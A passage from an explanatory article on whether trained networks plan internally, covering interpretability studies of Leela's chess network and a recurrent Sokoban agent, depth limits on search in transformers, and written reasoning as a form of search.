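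Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles to test whether look-ahead fails there and the middle layers find the right move by luck. The landing square of the third move was again unusually important, and cutting the same entry in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. A probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. By a stricter measure, which compares patching the third move's landing square with patching a random square, look-ahead was present in 86% of the forgotten puzzles they tested.

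They also tested whether the middle layers need look-ahead to find the solution, using puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. Cutting the L12H12 entry removed the move from first place in 30% of these puzzles, and also cutting a similar entry in another head raised this to 44%. In the control, cutting the most active other entry in each head did so in 7.5%. So look-ahead is necessary for a substantial share of these solutions. In the rest, the information may travel by other routes, or simpler patterns may be enough.

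In 63% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last attention step, so the final feed-forward step must displace it. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play overrides the solution. They used four measures from an old version of Stockfish, covering both kings' safety and each side's threats, and found that later layers increasingly favor moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

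They then steered the network by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations, chosen to weaken one of these preferences. The best setting, applied after layer 13, just before the last layer, made the network respond less to the opponent's threats. It recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the setting. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.5%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Random changes of the same size helped far less.

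This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failure, but the steered network also solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering did more than uncover hidden solutions. Because puzzles contain many sacrifices, any push towards aggression is likely to help with them. It might also make the network worse in ordinary games, as training on puzzles alone did to BT4.

The preference for safety is also reasonable in general, since most sacrifices lose. On solved puzzles, the last layer usually moves the network's probabilities closer to those a search would produce, but on forgotten puzzles it moves them further away in 77.5% of cases.

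### What explicit search repairs

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the network drops these solutions because its training targets favoured other moves. They ran the search that generates Leela's training targets on every forgotten puzzle. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, while the network's own probability for that move had a median of 16%. The training targets would therefore have been right, and the error comes from what the network learned. These positions probably never came up in training, so the network had to generalise from others in which caution was the better choice.

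Search corrects the mistake quickly, as shown by the share of forgotten puzzles in which Leela plays the right first move:

| Positions searched | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal network | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Move probabilities read before the last layer | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |

When Leela searches only one position, it plays the network's preferred move, so the normal network scores zero by definition. Searching eight positions corrects more than half of the failures. Taking the move probabilities from before the last layer reduces the number of positions needed, because the search starts with a higher probability on the correct move.

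The search succeeds because the network's value output judges the position well after the right move has been made. On average, it gives the player a 22% chance of winning before the move and 76% after the correct move. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, the value output is higher for the position after the correct move than for the one after the network's chosen move. Running the network again after a move gives it another 15 layers of computation, starting from a position where the sacrifice has already been made. The network would have needed at least two forward passes to use these evaluations to prefer the right move.

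### Look-ahead or a collection of heuristics?

Nearly all of these measurements are consistent with a network that only applies heuristics. The network may have learned that a knight sacrifice next to the king is strong if it opens a file that a rook can reach. To apply this rule in the example, the network has to check whether a rook can reach h4 and whether h6 is occupied. Information at h4 would then affect the choice of move, and a probe could find it there, even though the network never considers a future position.

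The altered boards don't rule this out. They show that the network can notice a detail that becomes important only two moves later, which a crude rule would miss. But Jenner and colleagues selected alterations that changed the network's choice, so their experiment can't measure how often the network overlooks such details.

The better argument against a pure collection of heuristics is that the same mechanisms apply so widely. L12H12 connects the landing squares of future and present moves in puzzles with different pieces on different parts of the board. The network uses rook heads to compute the effects of a future rook move and knight heads for a knight move. If Cruz is right, it also handles a fifth move much as it handles a third. A rule that covered all these cases would differ very little from a short look-ahead, because it would have to determine where a piece could go next, what it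 would attack from there, and whether that justifies the present move.

It would still fall well short of a search program. The effects are strongest in forcing lines with sacrifices and fade within a few moves. The experiments by Jenner and Cruz show that the network holds information about individual future moves, but not whether it represents the whole board after those moves. The forgotten puzzles and BT4's missed mate also show that other preferences can outweigh a correct calculation. On present evidence, the network looks a short way ahead in some tactical positions and combines the result with many learned preferences, including a general one for safety.

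### How the network does on the five tests

Leela's network passes the first test because it represents future moves, at least on the selected puzzles. The probe results are clear for the third move but weak for the seventh.

The network passes most of the second test, which is whether those representations cause its choice of move. Disturbing its representation of a future move's landing square makes the present move less likely, and cutting one connection between that square and the present move's square can have the same effect. The full test also requires researchers to insert a different future move and correctly predict which present move the network will then choose. These studies mostly damaged or removed information about future moves. Lin and colleagues inserted false information and got the expected response, but that information was about the present board.

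The network partly passes the third test, comparing alternatives by their outcomes. Cruz's experiment with two lines shows that making one continuation less attractive can shift the choice to the other move, and the separate pathways in BT4 are consistent with this. But the evidence comes from positions where two moves are almost equally attractive, and the network may just be ranking separate scores.

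The network alone can't use extra computation, so the fourth test can't be applied to it. By Garfinkel's standard, this counts as failing the test.

Research on Leela's network has not yet tried the fifth test, whether the network adapts to new goals or rules without retraining, although Cruz proposes trying slightly modified rules. The Chess960 results in the previous section come from a different and much weaker network. A useful experiment would give Leela's network unfamiliar starting positions and check whether L12H12 and the piece-specific heads still serve the same functions. A general look-ahead mechanism should keep working even where familiar opening patterns no longer help.

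## Does the Sokoban network plan, and why does it pause?

The best-studied Sokoban network works out routes for the boxes inside its activations and then follows them. On some levels it walks in a small circle before it touches a box, which gives it extra rounds of computation to improve the routes. Unlike Leela's network, it learned from rewards alone, with no search to imitate. It is also recurrent, so researchers can give it more time and watch what changes inside it.

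In Sokoban, a player moves around a grid of walls and floor and has to push every box onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so many mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner stays there, and a box in a narrow corridor can cut off the rest of the level. A player who considers only the next push can make a level unsolvable long before that becomes obvious.

The researchers used levels of 10 × 10 squares, including a border of walls, with four boxes and four targets. The agent gets +10 for finishing a level, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and a small penalty for every step. An agent that takes the nearest +1 may block another box and miss the +10.

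### A memory laid out like the board

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control how much of its memory it keeps, how much it adds and how much it passes on. In the convolutional version, the memory has the same layout as the board. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square, forming 32 grids called channels. To update a square, the layer combines information from that square and its eight neighbours, using the same small set of weights, called a kernel, everywhere on the board.

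A DRC(D, N) has D of these layers and runs the whole stack N times before each action. The usual version, DRC(3,3), applies nine layers in sequence per action, and its memory carries over to the next action. Information moves only one square per layer, so the network also feeds each channel's average and maximum over the whole board into the next round. A small ordinary network at the end turns the result into a probability for each of the four moves and an estimate of future reward.

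Guez and colleagues trained the DRC with a model-free method that makes an action more probable when it turns out better than the network estimated. Nothing in the design imitates a planning algorithm, although the memory is shaped like the board, which suits a game about moving boxes.

### The case from behaviour

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They argued that a planner should learn from limited data, generalise to new situations and make good use of extra thinking time.

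The DRC did well on all three. After 20 million steps of training, it solved 80% of unseen levels, compared with 25% for a plain convolutional network and 14% for a ResNet, a deeper feedforward design. After a billion steps, it solved 99%. An agent that ran simulations in a learned model of the game solved 84%, although its designers reported 90% in a somewhat different setup.

Guez and colleagues also trained networks on 10,000 levels instead of 900,000. The DRC(3,3) solved 6.5 percentage points fewer new levels than training levels, and the single-layer DRC(1,1) solved 33.5 points fewer. On levels with seven boxes instead of the four used in training, the larger network's performance fell by 3.5% and the smaller network's by 18.5%.

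To test whether extra thinking time helps, researchers made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This improved the DRC's results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. A recurrent network without the board-shaped memory did not improve.

The first two results are weak evidence of planning, because good general heuristics would also transfer to new levels. The ResNet eventually solved 96% of the ordinary levels with no memory. The gain from standing still is harder to explain without planning, but it could come from some other kind of settling in the network's memory. Guez and colleagues had no measurements from inside the network to rule this out.

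Explicit search could still do better, as in chess. On the hardest levels, a nine-layer DRC solved 80% in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by the small DRC solved 94% in ten hours.

### Reading the routes from the activations

Bush and colleagues looked inside a DRC(3,3) for two concepts that a planner might use, each defined for every square. The first is whether the agent will later step onto the square and, if so, from which direction. The second is whether the agent will push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction. Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

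They trained linear probes whose only input was the 32 numbers one layer stored for one square. These probes did far better than probes given the raw board at that square, and adding the eight neighbouring squares to their input helped very little, so the network seems to store its intentions for a square at that square. The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets.

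Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar probes on a DRC they had trained, using hard levels. Their probe for box directions correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed moves and false alarms, was 86.4%. The probe for the agent's directions scored 72.3%.

Bush and colleagues then watched the arrows change from one round of computation to the next. Some routes grew forwards from a box, others grew backwards from a target, and several could grow at once. Computer scientists call searching from both ends bidirectional search.

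In one level, the first route took a box down a short corridor to the nearest target. Pushing it there would have sealed off another box and target. Within a few rounds, the arrows switched to a longer route that left the corridor open. In another level, two boxes initially had routes to the same target. The network then rerouted the only one that could reach a different target.

Bush and colleagues chose these examples from levels they had designed to make plans easy to see, so the examples don't show how often the network corrects itself. Taufeeque and colleagues found a simple level in which their agent fails to correct itself and endlessly tries to put two boxes on the same target.

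Bush and colleagues also changed levels in ways that did not occur in training. When they blocked a planned route with a new wall partway through a level, the network planned another route. It also planned routes on boards with the agent removed, though on some of these boards the routes later disappeared for unknown reasons.

### Making the agent follow another plan

To test whether the routes control behaviour, Bush and colleagues edited them. Adding a probe's weights w for one of its answers to the network's numbers g at a square,

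g′ = g + w

makes the network represent that answer more strongly there.

They built levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one, and it normally took the short one. They then edited a layer of the network, adding "never" to squares on the short path and the right direction to the first square of the long path. They left the rest of the long path unedited. The agent solved between 90% and 99% of the levels by the long path, depending on which layer they edited. Random edits of similar size made it take the long path about 30% of the time, with large differences between runs.

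In a second set of levels, a box had a short and a long route to its target. Edits to the third layer made the agent push the box the long way in 80.6% of levels, compared with 4.1% for random edits. Edits to the first layer did so in 56.2% of levels, compared with 31.5% for random edits. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the rest of the decoded plan also changed to fit the new route.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harsher test, with 24,000 edits in ordinary difficult levels. Their edits to a box's next direction worked only 49.3% of the time. Many of the failures would have pushed the box into a position from which it could never reach a target. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without causing such a simple deadlock, the success rate rose to 82.5%. Part of this rise comes from having three attempts instead of one, but the network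 does seem to resist edits that would make the level unsolvable. After a harmless but inefficient edit, it usually returned to a better plan as soon as they stopped intervening.

### What the network does with more time

Taufeeque and colleagues define a "thinking step" as one in which the network receives the same board again and its chosen action has no effect. Six thinking steps at the start of a level raised the success rate by 4.7%, though *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* attributes the same gain to ten. More than 16 made the results slightly worse.

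While the agent pauses, the routes that probes detect in its network get longer and predict its later moves more accurately. Bush and colleagues found the same over five thinking steps, or 15 rounds of computation. They also tested copies of their agent saved early in training and found that it began to benefit reliably from thinking steps only once probes could decode its plans well.

Extra thinking time helps mainly by preventing a hasty first push. Without thinking steps, the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early on levels that it could solve when given six. In one such level, the agent without thinking steps starts by moving box C one square to the right. It then blocks box B's path while pushing box A, and can no longer solve the level. With thinking steps, it delivers A first, which leaves room for B and C.

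More time doesn't always lead to a better plan. In another level, thinking steps caused the agent to deliver the boxes in an order that required more walking.

### Why walk in circles?

The ordinary agent cannot stand still in open space because its only actions are the four moves. At the start of some levels, it leaves a square and returns to it without moving a box, which Taufeeque and colleagues call pacing. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1 in their version of the game, so at first sight training should have removed pacing.

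Pacing can increase the total reward if it prevents a mistake. A circle of four steps reduces the reward by 0.4, and finishing a level adds 10. Ignoring the lower weight that training gives to later rewards, the circle is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than four percentage points.

Some of the agent's cycles look aimless. In a level with two equally good paths, it walked three steps to the right, came back and went left. Once a level becomes impossible, it walks in circles until time runs out. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore needed evidence to distinguish cycles that give the network more time to compute from those that do nothing. They collected 13,702 cycles on medium levels and found that most began within the first five steps, when a mistake can do the most harm.

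They next compared steps in cycles with steps at the same point in other episodes, this time on hard levels. The plan's F1 score was 51% when a cycle began and 68% at the comparison steps. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 in the other episodes, and the plan grew by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37. The plan may improve faster during cycles partly because it starts out worse and has more room to improve.

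Two interventions give stronger evidence. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early cycles. Taufeeque and colleagues also waited until the agent was about to begin a cycle and replaced the cycle with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then spent at least 30 steps on the same path it would have taken after the cycle. Thirty steps is the median length of a whole solution in the ordinary training levels. In those cases, the agent gained time from the cycle, and the walking itself made no difference.

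To test whether training rewards the delay, Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the network with a fifth action, standing still, and varied its penalty from 0.05 to 0.1 per step. When the penalty was smaller, the agent stood still more and walked in circles less. The total time it spent on both stayed about the same or fell slightly. If the circles had been pure waste, training should have reduced that total instead of replacing them with a less penalized way to wait. However, the success rate fell from 70% to 60% across these versions, a drop that is not trivial, though the researchers describe the rates as similar.

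They call most of the pacing deliberate, which is best read as a claim about what training selected. A probe for whether the agent was currently in a cycle had an F1 score of 31%, not far above the 12.8% for always answering yes, so the network may not represent that it is waiting. It could have just learned to make harmless moves when no plan for a push is strong enough.

### How the network builds a route

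Four of the same researchers traced the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, using the network from the 2024 study. They could read most of the plan without probes. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 store future movement. Twenty of these show a box's direction, ten show the agent's, and the rest combine several directions. A high value in a "down" channel at a given square means a box there will move down.

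Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 path channels chosen at random lowered it by 41.3%.

The channels also divide into short-term ones, which cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term ones, which cover moves 10 to 50 steps away. If one box has to move right across a square and another later has to move down across it, a long-term channel stores the second move until the first is over.

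We can follow the mechanism in a small level based on one of their examples. B is the box, T is the target, # is a wall, and all the other squares are floor:

```
 .  .  .  .  .
 .  B  a  b  .
 .  c  #  d  .
 .  e  f  T  .
 .  .  .  .  .
```

The agent can push the box down through c to e and then right through f, or right through a to b and then down through d. The two routes are equally long.

1. The network starts pieces of route at both ends. The down and right channels become active at B. Beside the target, the right channel becomes active at f and the down channel at d, because a push in that direction from either square lands the box on T.
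2. Kernels then extend the pieces. One copies "down" from B to c, working forwards, and another copies "right" from f to e, working backwards. Weaker kernels handle turns, and they join "down" at c to "right" at e. The other route grows in the same way on the other side of the wall.
3. Walls and targets stop the growth. As a route spreads towards the middle square, the wall there contributes a negative value that cancels it.
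4. At B, the down and right channels now compete. Each strengthens itself and weakens the other, so a small initial advantage grows until one of them shuts off.
5. The agent's channels copy the winning push, shifted by one square. To push the box down, the agent has to stand above it, so its own route leads there. Further channels pick out the first move of that route, and the network plays it.

Some invented numbers show how the competition in step 4 works. Suppose "down" starts at 1.00 and "right" at 0.90, and each round multiplies a channel's value by 1.2 and subtracts half of its rival's old value. The values become 0.75 and 0.58, then 0.61 and 0.32, then 0.57 and 0.08. In the next round, "right" falls below zero. The real network has many more influences on each channel, but the principle is the same.

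In the researchers' version of the level, both routes appeared during the first step, and "down" won at the box's square during the second because its self-reinforcement is slightly stronger. This bias is built in and unrelated to the quality of the route. When the researchers cut the connections between the down and right channels, both routes stayed active.

The same kernels that extend a route also erase it when it is blocked. In a larger test level, the backward route from the target reached a junction and continued straight, because the kernels for straight lines are stronger than those for turns. It ran into one wall, turned, and ran into another. The negative value at the second wall then spread back along the route and weakened it at the junction, which let the alternative route grow from there to the box. When the researchers forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the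 route went straight through it.

They repeated this intervention at points in 512 levels where a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. Making the square positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The lower figure is unsurprising because short-term channels also use negative values for competition between directions.

### How does this differ from tree search?

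AlphaZero's tree search evaluates complete positions one after another and keeps separate statistics for each branch. The DRC builds parts of many routes at once on a single map of the current board, starting from both the boxes and the targets. The mechanism described in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* does not represent the complete board as it would look after several pushes. But the extension kernels contain part of a model of the game, since they encode where a box ends up after a push in each direction.

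It is less clear whether the network compares alternatives by their outcomes. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that it doesn't search by generating several plans, predicting how each would turn out and choosing the best. They looked for a separate value attached to each plan and found none. The later study describes something closer to a comparison, in which routes compete, targets strengthen them and obstacles weaken them. But a route's strength doesn't measure the reward it would bring.

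In one experiment, the researchers gave the network a level with a route of 13 squares and another of 7, and filled in both routes in its memory except for the last two squares of each. The network chose the longer route. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter. A planner that counted steps would have chosen the shorter route both times. The DRC chooses whichever route connects first and most strongly. In ordinary levels that is usually the shorter one, since every route starts from nothing and grows at about the same speed.

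*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* presents the agent as a real example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The evidence supports this if the goal is to connect boxes to targets by routes that avoid obstacles. It doesn't show that the network estimates the total reward of each plan and picks the plan with the highest total.

### Larger levels

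The part of the DRC that draws the routes can process a board of any size, but its final stage fits only 10 × 10 boards. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that stage with probes that read the next move. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than the training levels in both dimensions, and 221 of 486 that were no larger. The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of the training levels. Many of the test levels are difficult for people and the probes were imperfect, so the route-drawing probably generalises better than these low totals suggest.

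A simpler test used a winding corridor of adjustable length. The network solved every version up to 15 × 15 squares and none larger, however many thinking steps it had. The later study found that it fails because the values in the path channels fade as a route gets longer, since training never required the kernels to sustain such long routes. Multiplying certain kernels by 1.2 allowed the network to solve corridors up to 25 × 25, and the test level with the blocked route up to 40 × 40. (The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its detailed account gives 1.2 and shows the network going round in a loop at 1.4.) The researchers used their account of the mechanism to predict which weights to change, so the success of the repair is good evidence for that account.

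The researchers still don't know what determines when the network switches from one box to another. Moving the agent by a single square also sometimes changes the network's plan for no apparent reason.

### Smaller networks and other designs

The single-layer DRC(1,1) computes one layer per action, compared with nine for the DRC(3,3). Taufeeque and colleagues could still read a plan from it, with an F1 score of 72.3% on medium levels, though noticeably less well for moves far ahead. The plan improved with thinking steps. The network also moved in cycles, and thinking steps removed about 60% of the early ones, compared with 75% for the larger network, so more of the smaller network's cycles may be accidental.

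Their ResNet has no memory between steps, which makes it a useful comparison. A probe read box directions from it with an F1 score of 84.5% and predicted about 80% of moves 50 steps ahead. The plan formed across the early and middle layers of a single forward pass and did not improve between steps. Pacing would not help this network, because returning to the same board would only repeat the same computation. It solved 59.4% of medium levels, while the DRC(3,3) solved 76.6%. A feedforward network can therefore represent a long plan, but being able to refine a plan over several steps seems to help on harder levels.

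The researchers also found path channels, extension kernels and competition between directions in four more DRC(3,3) networks, which they trained from different random starting weights. In the main network, the competition emerged after about 19 million steps, less than 1% of its training. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in DRCs with other numbers of rounds and in a ResNet, and they have preliminary results from a DRC that plays Mini PacMan. However, the detailed mechanism has been worked out only for DRC(3,3) networks playing Sokoban. A transformer that plays a game without fixed routes might plan quite differently.

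### The agent's score on the five tests

| Test | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Future represented | Yes | Probes show box moves 50 steps ahead |
| Future causes the choice | Yes | Editing a route makes the agent follow a different one |
| Alternatives compared | In part | Rival routes compete, and blocked ones disappear |
| More computation helps | Yes, modestly | Six thinking steps raise the success rate by 4.7% |
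| Adapts to changed goals or rules | In part | It copes with new walls, more boxes and larger boards |

The result on the second test is stronger than for Leela, because Bush and colleagues inserted a different future into the network and correctly predicted what the agent would do. The result on the third test depends on what counts as an outcome. The network abandons a route because it predicts that the route leads into a wall, but when two routes both work, it may choose the one it constructs faster or the one a built-in bias favors.

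The 4.7% gain on the fourth test is smaller than the dramatic improvement Garfinkel had in mind, but it doesn't count any benefit from the time the agent already gives itself by pacing. The gain also seems to come from planning, since the plan gets longer and the agent avoids early mistakes.

On the fifth test, the experiments changed the board but kept the goal, so they don't show what the agent would do if, for example, boxes had to stay off the targets. Because its kernels extend routes towards targets, it would probably keep pushing boxes onto them until someone retrained it.

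## How much planning can a policy network contain, and how much must it?

Leela's network has 15 layers and represents moves up to about the seventh in a line, and the Sokoban agent improves its plans when it gets extra computation steps. Both results suggest that the number of computations a network can do in sequence limits how far ahead it can plan. There may also be a minimum amount of planning a network must contain, if any agent that is good enough at varied tasks must learn a model of its environment.

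### Steps in sequence and steps in parallel

A layer of Leela's network updates all 64 squares at once, but it can't use a result that only a later layer computes. Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step, so the network can perform about 30 steps in sequence, each of which may consist of many thousands of small calculations.

This doesn't limit the network to looking 30 moves ahead. Imagine a row of numbered boxes, each containing a note with the number of another box. To follow the notes for eight moves from box 1, you have to open eight boxes in turn. But if every box can be updated at the same time, three rounds are enough. In the first round, each note is replaced by the number in the box it points to, so it now shows where two moves lead. The second round gives the result of four moves, and the third gives the result of eight. Ten rounds cover 1,024 moves.

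But the shortcut has to update every box in every round, including the ones that turn out not to matter. In chess, the boxes would be positions. With 30 legal moves per position, there are about 810,000 sequences of four moves, counting both players' moves. Leela's network passes 64 × 768 = 49,152 numbers from one layer to the next, so it couldn't keep even one number for each sequence and has to concentrate on a few promising lines.

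Tree search also concentrates on a few lines, but it chooses them based on what it has already found, which takes many sequential steps. If a 15-layer network evaluates 800 positions one after another, the search passes through 12,000 layers.

In principle, a network with a fixed number of layers could play perfect chess on an ordinary board. Even a shallow network could store the best move for every legal position if it had a separate unit for each of the roughly 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ positions. The proven limits on fixed-depth networks apply to problems that can grow without bound. For example, to tell whether two points in a graph are connected, a transformer needs a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the graph's size. In practice, the limit for chess depends on how much fits into a network that someone can afford to build, and on what the network learns in training. A forcing line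 with one sensible reply to each move involves few positions, so several moves of it could fit into 15 layers. Researchers have found the clearest look-ahead in Leela in lines of this kind.

### What extra layers bring in chess

Ruoss and colleagues tested the effect of depth by training transformers with different numbers of layers, making the deeper networks narrower so that each had about 9 million parameters. They reasoned that a transformer might spread an iterative computation, such as a search, over its layers.

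| Layers | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 40.5% | 44.3% |
| 8 | 79.5% | 60.7% |
| 16 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| 32 | 79.5% | 61.2% |

Networks with eight layers do far better than those with two or four, but further layers add little. On 1,000 puzzles, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so we can't confidently rank the three deepest networks.

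The four-layer network did worse than the two-layer one on both measures, so an unlucky selection of puzzles is not a good explanation. Its training may have gone badly, or its combination of width and depth may have been poor. Either way, the result is a reason not to read much into small differences elsewhere in the table.

Further steps of calculation may still be useful in chess, even though performance levelled off after eight layers. At a fixed total size, a 32-layer network has only a quarter as many parameters per layer as an 8-layer one, so the weakness of each step may cancel the benefit of having more steps. The networks also scored one legal move at a time and received that move as input, so they didn't have to generate the first move of a line. A better test of depth would keep the width constant and let the total size grow.

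### Networks that find paths

It is hard to say how much calculation a chess position requires. Path-finding puzzles are more convenient for research because the experimenter knows exactly how many steps separate the start from the goal.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) tested a six-layer transformer on trees with 16 nodes. The input was a shuffled list of the tree's links, plus the root and a goal at the tip of one branch, and the network had to write out the path from root to goal. Nothing at a fork shows which branch is right, so the network has to trace the connection between root and goal before it can name the first step. It wrote the entire path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

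The network's first layer attaches to each node the identity of its parent. The network then starts at the goal, and each of the five remaining layers can look up the parent of the node the previous layer reached. To check this, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a layer's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. If the layer only passes on which node it has reached, the replacement should make no difference, and for paths of up to five steps it made almost none.

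For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores the resulting pieces of path at input positions it no longer needs, and joins pieces that overlap. Disturbing the stored pieces did little harm on paths of up to five steps but considerable harm on longer ones. When climbing can't resolve a case, the network prefers, as a rule of thumb, a branch that doesn't end at the next node. The same network can therefore calculate the answer to an easy problem and partly guess the answer to a hard one, a difference that can't be seen in its overall score of 99.7%.

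*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) reports a faster method in transformers trained on diagrams of points joined by one-way links. For each point, the network stores a set of other points reachable from it. If point 3 is in the set for point 1, and point 5 is in the set for point 3, the next layer can add 5 to the set for 1. This is much like the trick with the boxes, and the number of points the network can search grows exponentially with its number of layers. One six-layer network almost perfectly solved problems that required looking up to 20 steps ahead.

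Whether a network learned this method depended heavily on its training data. In randomly generated diagrams, looking one or two steps ahead is usually enough, and a network trained on them did badly on problems that required looking further, even at distances it had seen in training. The successful network learned from problems in which every distance was equally common and shortcuts didn't work. When its training problems went up to 12 steps, it also solved problems of 13 and 14 steps, but none longer.

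Chess training probably has more in common with the random diagrams. In most positions, a player can find a good move without calculating far ahead, so a network can greatly reduce its training loss by learning general preferences. This may partly explain why Leela's network finds some sacrifices in its middle layers and then drops them.

Larger diagrams were harder to learn, and adding parameters didn't help. Saparov and colleagues found the same pattern when they rewrote the links as English sentences of the form "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", although they used small models trained only on this task, not general language models. They conclude that standard training will not teach future transformers to search robustly. That is a bold extrapolation from small models and a task designed to make every shortcut fail. Their results are better evidence that a network can have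 enough layers for a search and still not learn one.

### Can a network absorb tree search cheaply?

When GPT-3 was new, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that neural networks are extremely inefficient at some kinds of computation, such as MCTS. Engineers programmed AlphaZero to use MCTS. A recurrent network could in principle learn the same procedure, but Byrnes guessed, with low confidence, that it might be a million times less efficient than ordinary code. He also thought that a fixed number of layers limits how long a transformer can work on a problem, whereas a person can keep thinking about a hard one.

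One critic replied that engineers had already built networks with a small search tree inside them, without such overhead. More importantly, the critic argued, a network can get the benefit of a search without carrying one out. Search mostly corrects occasional blind spots in an already strong policy, according to the critic, and a larger network could do without it given perhaps ten to a thousand times more computation. The critic cited Andy Jones's experiments on board games, but another participant doubted that they applied. That participant also pointed out that AlphaGo Zero was much weaker without search, and that on a small Go board, MuZero without search played worse than a program of strong amateur level.

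Byrnes accepted that he had stated his claim too broadly and narrowed it to the claim that any *particular* architecture will be very inefficient at some kinds of computation. In 2023, he added a note telling readers not to assume he still agreed with what he had written.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing copying the steps of MCTS inside a network with choosing the moves that a search would choose. Copying the steps might well be as wasteful as Byrnes feared, and no one has found Leela's network or the Sokoban agent doing it. But on puzzles, networks can choose the moves well with a reasonable amount of computation.

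The critic's view is harder to defend for playing strength, where the gap between networks and search is larger. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether further scaling would let their transformer catch up with Stockfish. Even a network that matches a one-second search may still lose to a one-minute search.

### Adding steps without adding layers

Recurrence, as in the Sokoban agent, is the simplest way around the limit on layers. A feedforward network could similarly apply one block of layers several times before it produces an output. Brinkmann and colleagues' network had to learn to look up a parent separately in each of five layers, because its layers don't share weights. With a repeated layer, it would need to learn this only once, and an operator could then run the layer more times for a taller tree. This might not work far beyond the number of repetitions used in training, just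 as extra steps don't help the Sokoban agent on very long routes.

A language model can perform more sequential steps of computation by writing text before it answers. In each forward pass it produces one token, a word or part of a word, and the next pass reads that token along with everything before it. If a model with 50 layers writes 2,000 tokens before it answers, the computation can pass through as many as 100,000 layers in sequence. The top layer's result reaches the next pass only through the token produced, so the text works like a notepad for intermediate results.

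Theorists have proved that a transformer that writes out intermediate steps can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. Saparov and colleagues point out that the proof doesn't show that training would find the right weights for a given task. When they let their own models write out a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another, the models needed only a constant number of layers and learned the task more easily, but they still struggled with larger diagrams.

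*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) examines whether a longer written output can replace depth in a single-layer transformer. The task is again to find a path from the root of a tree to a goal. The transformer first writes the path from the goal up to the root, which involves no choices because each node has only one parent. It then has to recognise that it has reached the root and write the same path in reverse. The transformer therefore does in its written output the climbing that Brinkmann and colleagues' network did across its layers.

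### Is written reasoning a kind of search?

How much planning a policy network must contain depends on what the model writes. If a language model writes only the correct path through a maze, one junction at a time, it has to work out within a single forward pass where each turning leads to avoid a wrong turn, so any search is hidden inside the network. If the model can also write that it tried the left turning, hit a dead end and went back, much of the search is visible in the text.

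In systems such as Tree of Thoughts, the language model generates and evaluates possible next steps, and a separate program tracks the branches and selects which to extend. This is explicit search, with the language model in roughly the role of AlphaZero's network.

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning can also teach a model to search without anyone showing it when to branch or turn back. It adds that an agent is usually not given the tree it must search. A model looking for a fault in a program, for example, finds out what a change does only after trying it. In the path-finding studies described above, by contrast, the input included the whole diagram.

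Written reasoning of this kind is best described as a mixture of explicit search and learned planning. The alternatives are explicit, because anyone can read them, but the network has learned how to generate, judge and abandon them. Each written step also depends on a forward pass that may involve some unwritten look-ahead.

But a model may answer better after writing more without having searched. Brinkmann and colleagues mention a study in which adding uninformative tokens to a prompt improved language models' performance, presumably because the extra positions allowed more computation. To test whether the content of the text matters, an experimenter could edit it, for instance by changing a written dead end into a success. If the model then takes that branch, the written search is guiding its choice.

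### What a competent agent must have learned

The lower limit is on what a network must know, not how much it must compute. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, however it was trained. The model consists of the probabilities that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

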